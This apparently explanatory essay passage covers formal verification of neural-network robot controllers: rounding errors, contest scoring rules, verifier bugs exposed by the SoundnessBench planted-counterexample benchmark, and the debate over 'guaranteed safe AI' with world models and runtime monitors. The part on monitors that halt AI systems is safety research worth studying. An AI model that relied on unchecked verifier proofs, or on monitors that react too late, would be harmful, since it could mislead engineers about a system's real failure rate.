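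Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. Their final policies did transfer better, but they had also trained for longer and on harder starts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the region's size. Each policy also made only three consecutive flights in Gazebo, and even three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

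### Whether verifiers give correct answers

The argument so far depends on the reported proof being correct. A verifier is a large program, and its method is usually proved sound for exact real numbers, while both the verifier and the robot calculate with rounded ones. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but do the arithmetic in a different order can therefore produce slightly different actions. A test run avoids this problem if it uses the same software and hardware as the robot.

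Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. The toy policy u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) satisfies u ≥ 0.5 for every x between −0.5 and 1. At x = −0.50005, just outside this range, u is 0.49995, slightly below 0.5. Earlier verification contests allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so the organisers could in principle have accepted both a proof of such a property and a counterexample to it.

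For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the stated region. They checked each one by running the network on it with one fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could overturn another tool's proof. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. These rules make the scoring consistent, though the standard software also rounds its numbers.

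Bugs are a more serious concern. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported a proof for every query about a group of image classifiers called vision transformers. No tool had found a counterexample, so the contest had no direct way to refute these claims. The organisers later traced them to a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *SoundnessBench* to catch such errors. They train a network to misclassify, by a small margin, a chosen input near a correctly classified example. At the same time, they train it to withstand attacks everywhere else nearby, so that a gradient search is unlikely to find the planted counterexample. They discard any query where a stronger attack can find it. The benchmark contains 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Several of its creators also work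 on α,β-CROWN.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench query in the 2025 contest had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have passed by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version had 60 queries, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and vibecheck 39, while PyRAT found seven and CORA none, so the planted counterexamples are still hard for most tools to find.

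The next table lists every tool that received a penalty in the main part of the 2026 contest.

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalised answers | Where the penalties arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | text classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | shifted images (7), aircraft networks (3) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
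| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | text classifiers (54), malware (2), aircraft networks (1), cersyve (1) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generator |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | nearly every benchmark it entered |

Not all of these are false proofs, because the organisers also penalised tools that reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, never produced an accepted counterexample, which probably explains most of its total. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v received no penalties.

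The contest can also miss false proofs, since it normally counts a proof as correct unless another tool refutes it. On the same vision transformers in 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and no tool found a counterexample. This is the same pattern as Marabou's result in 2023. ACT may have the best method for these networks, or it may have a bug, and the scores don't show which.

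When an engineer uses a proof to support a claim of one failure in a million, even one wrong answer from the verifier in about 3,000 would be the largest source of doubt in that claim. The rate for ordinary queries may be much lower, since α,β-CROWN's one penalty came on a benchmark designed to provoke errors. Running two unrelated verifiers helps if their bugs differ. It is better for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check each step. Some tools already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the contest.

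A proof can pass a checker even if the query is wrong. The code error in the planar aircraft proof was in the query, so neither SoundnessBench nor a proof checker would have detected it.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same disagreement exists about AI systems far beyond robot control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance where a single failure could be catastrophic.

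Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. In the terms used here, either nobody could find a trustworthy value of d for a city or a human body, or the value would be so large that no useful system could pass.

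Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that a monitor can stop the system when observations fall outside the model's predictions. This approach works for a drone that can land within seconds of an unexpected gust, but it is much less convincing when the harm happens before the monitor can react or when stopping is itself dangerous. The robot studies give some support to both sides, since engineers can bound the error for a drone in a cage, but even an indoor corridor contained reflections that the model lacked.

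### A comparison at equal cost

None of these studies gave proof and sampling the same resources. A fair experiment would take one physical task, such as flying a quadrotor between waypoints, and about 40 policies of varying quality. Two teams would receive equal amounts of engineers' time, computing and flights. One would build a model, measure its error and attempt proofs. The other would use all its resources for simulated and real runs, including guided searches for failures. For each policy, each team would approve it for stated conditions with a limit on its failure rate, reject it, or report that it could not decide.

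A third group would then fly every policy many times without knowing the verdicts. It should include some conditions the teams knew about and some they did not, such as a steady wind or a heavier battery. The most important measurement would be how many approved policies fail more often than their stated limit. The group should also count the safe policies that each team rejected or left undecided, since a method could avoid dangerous mistakes by approving nothing. It should also give both teams a retrained version of each policy and measure how much work a new verdict takes, because a reusable error measurement should give proof an advantage there.

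It is practical to show by flying that a policy fails less than 1 percent of the time. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, so 40 policies would need about 12,000 flights of 20 seconds, or 66 hours in the air. Showing with the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million flights would take almost two years of continuous flying for each policy.
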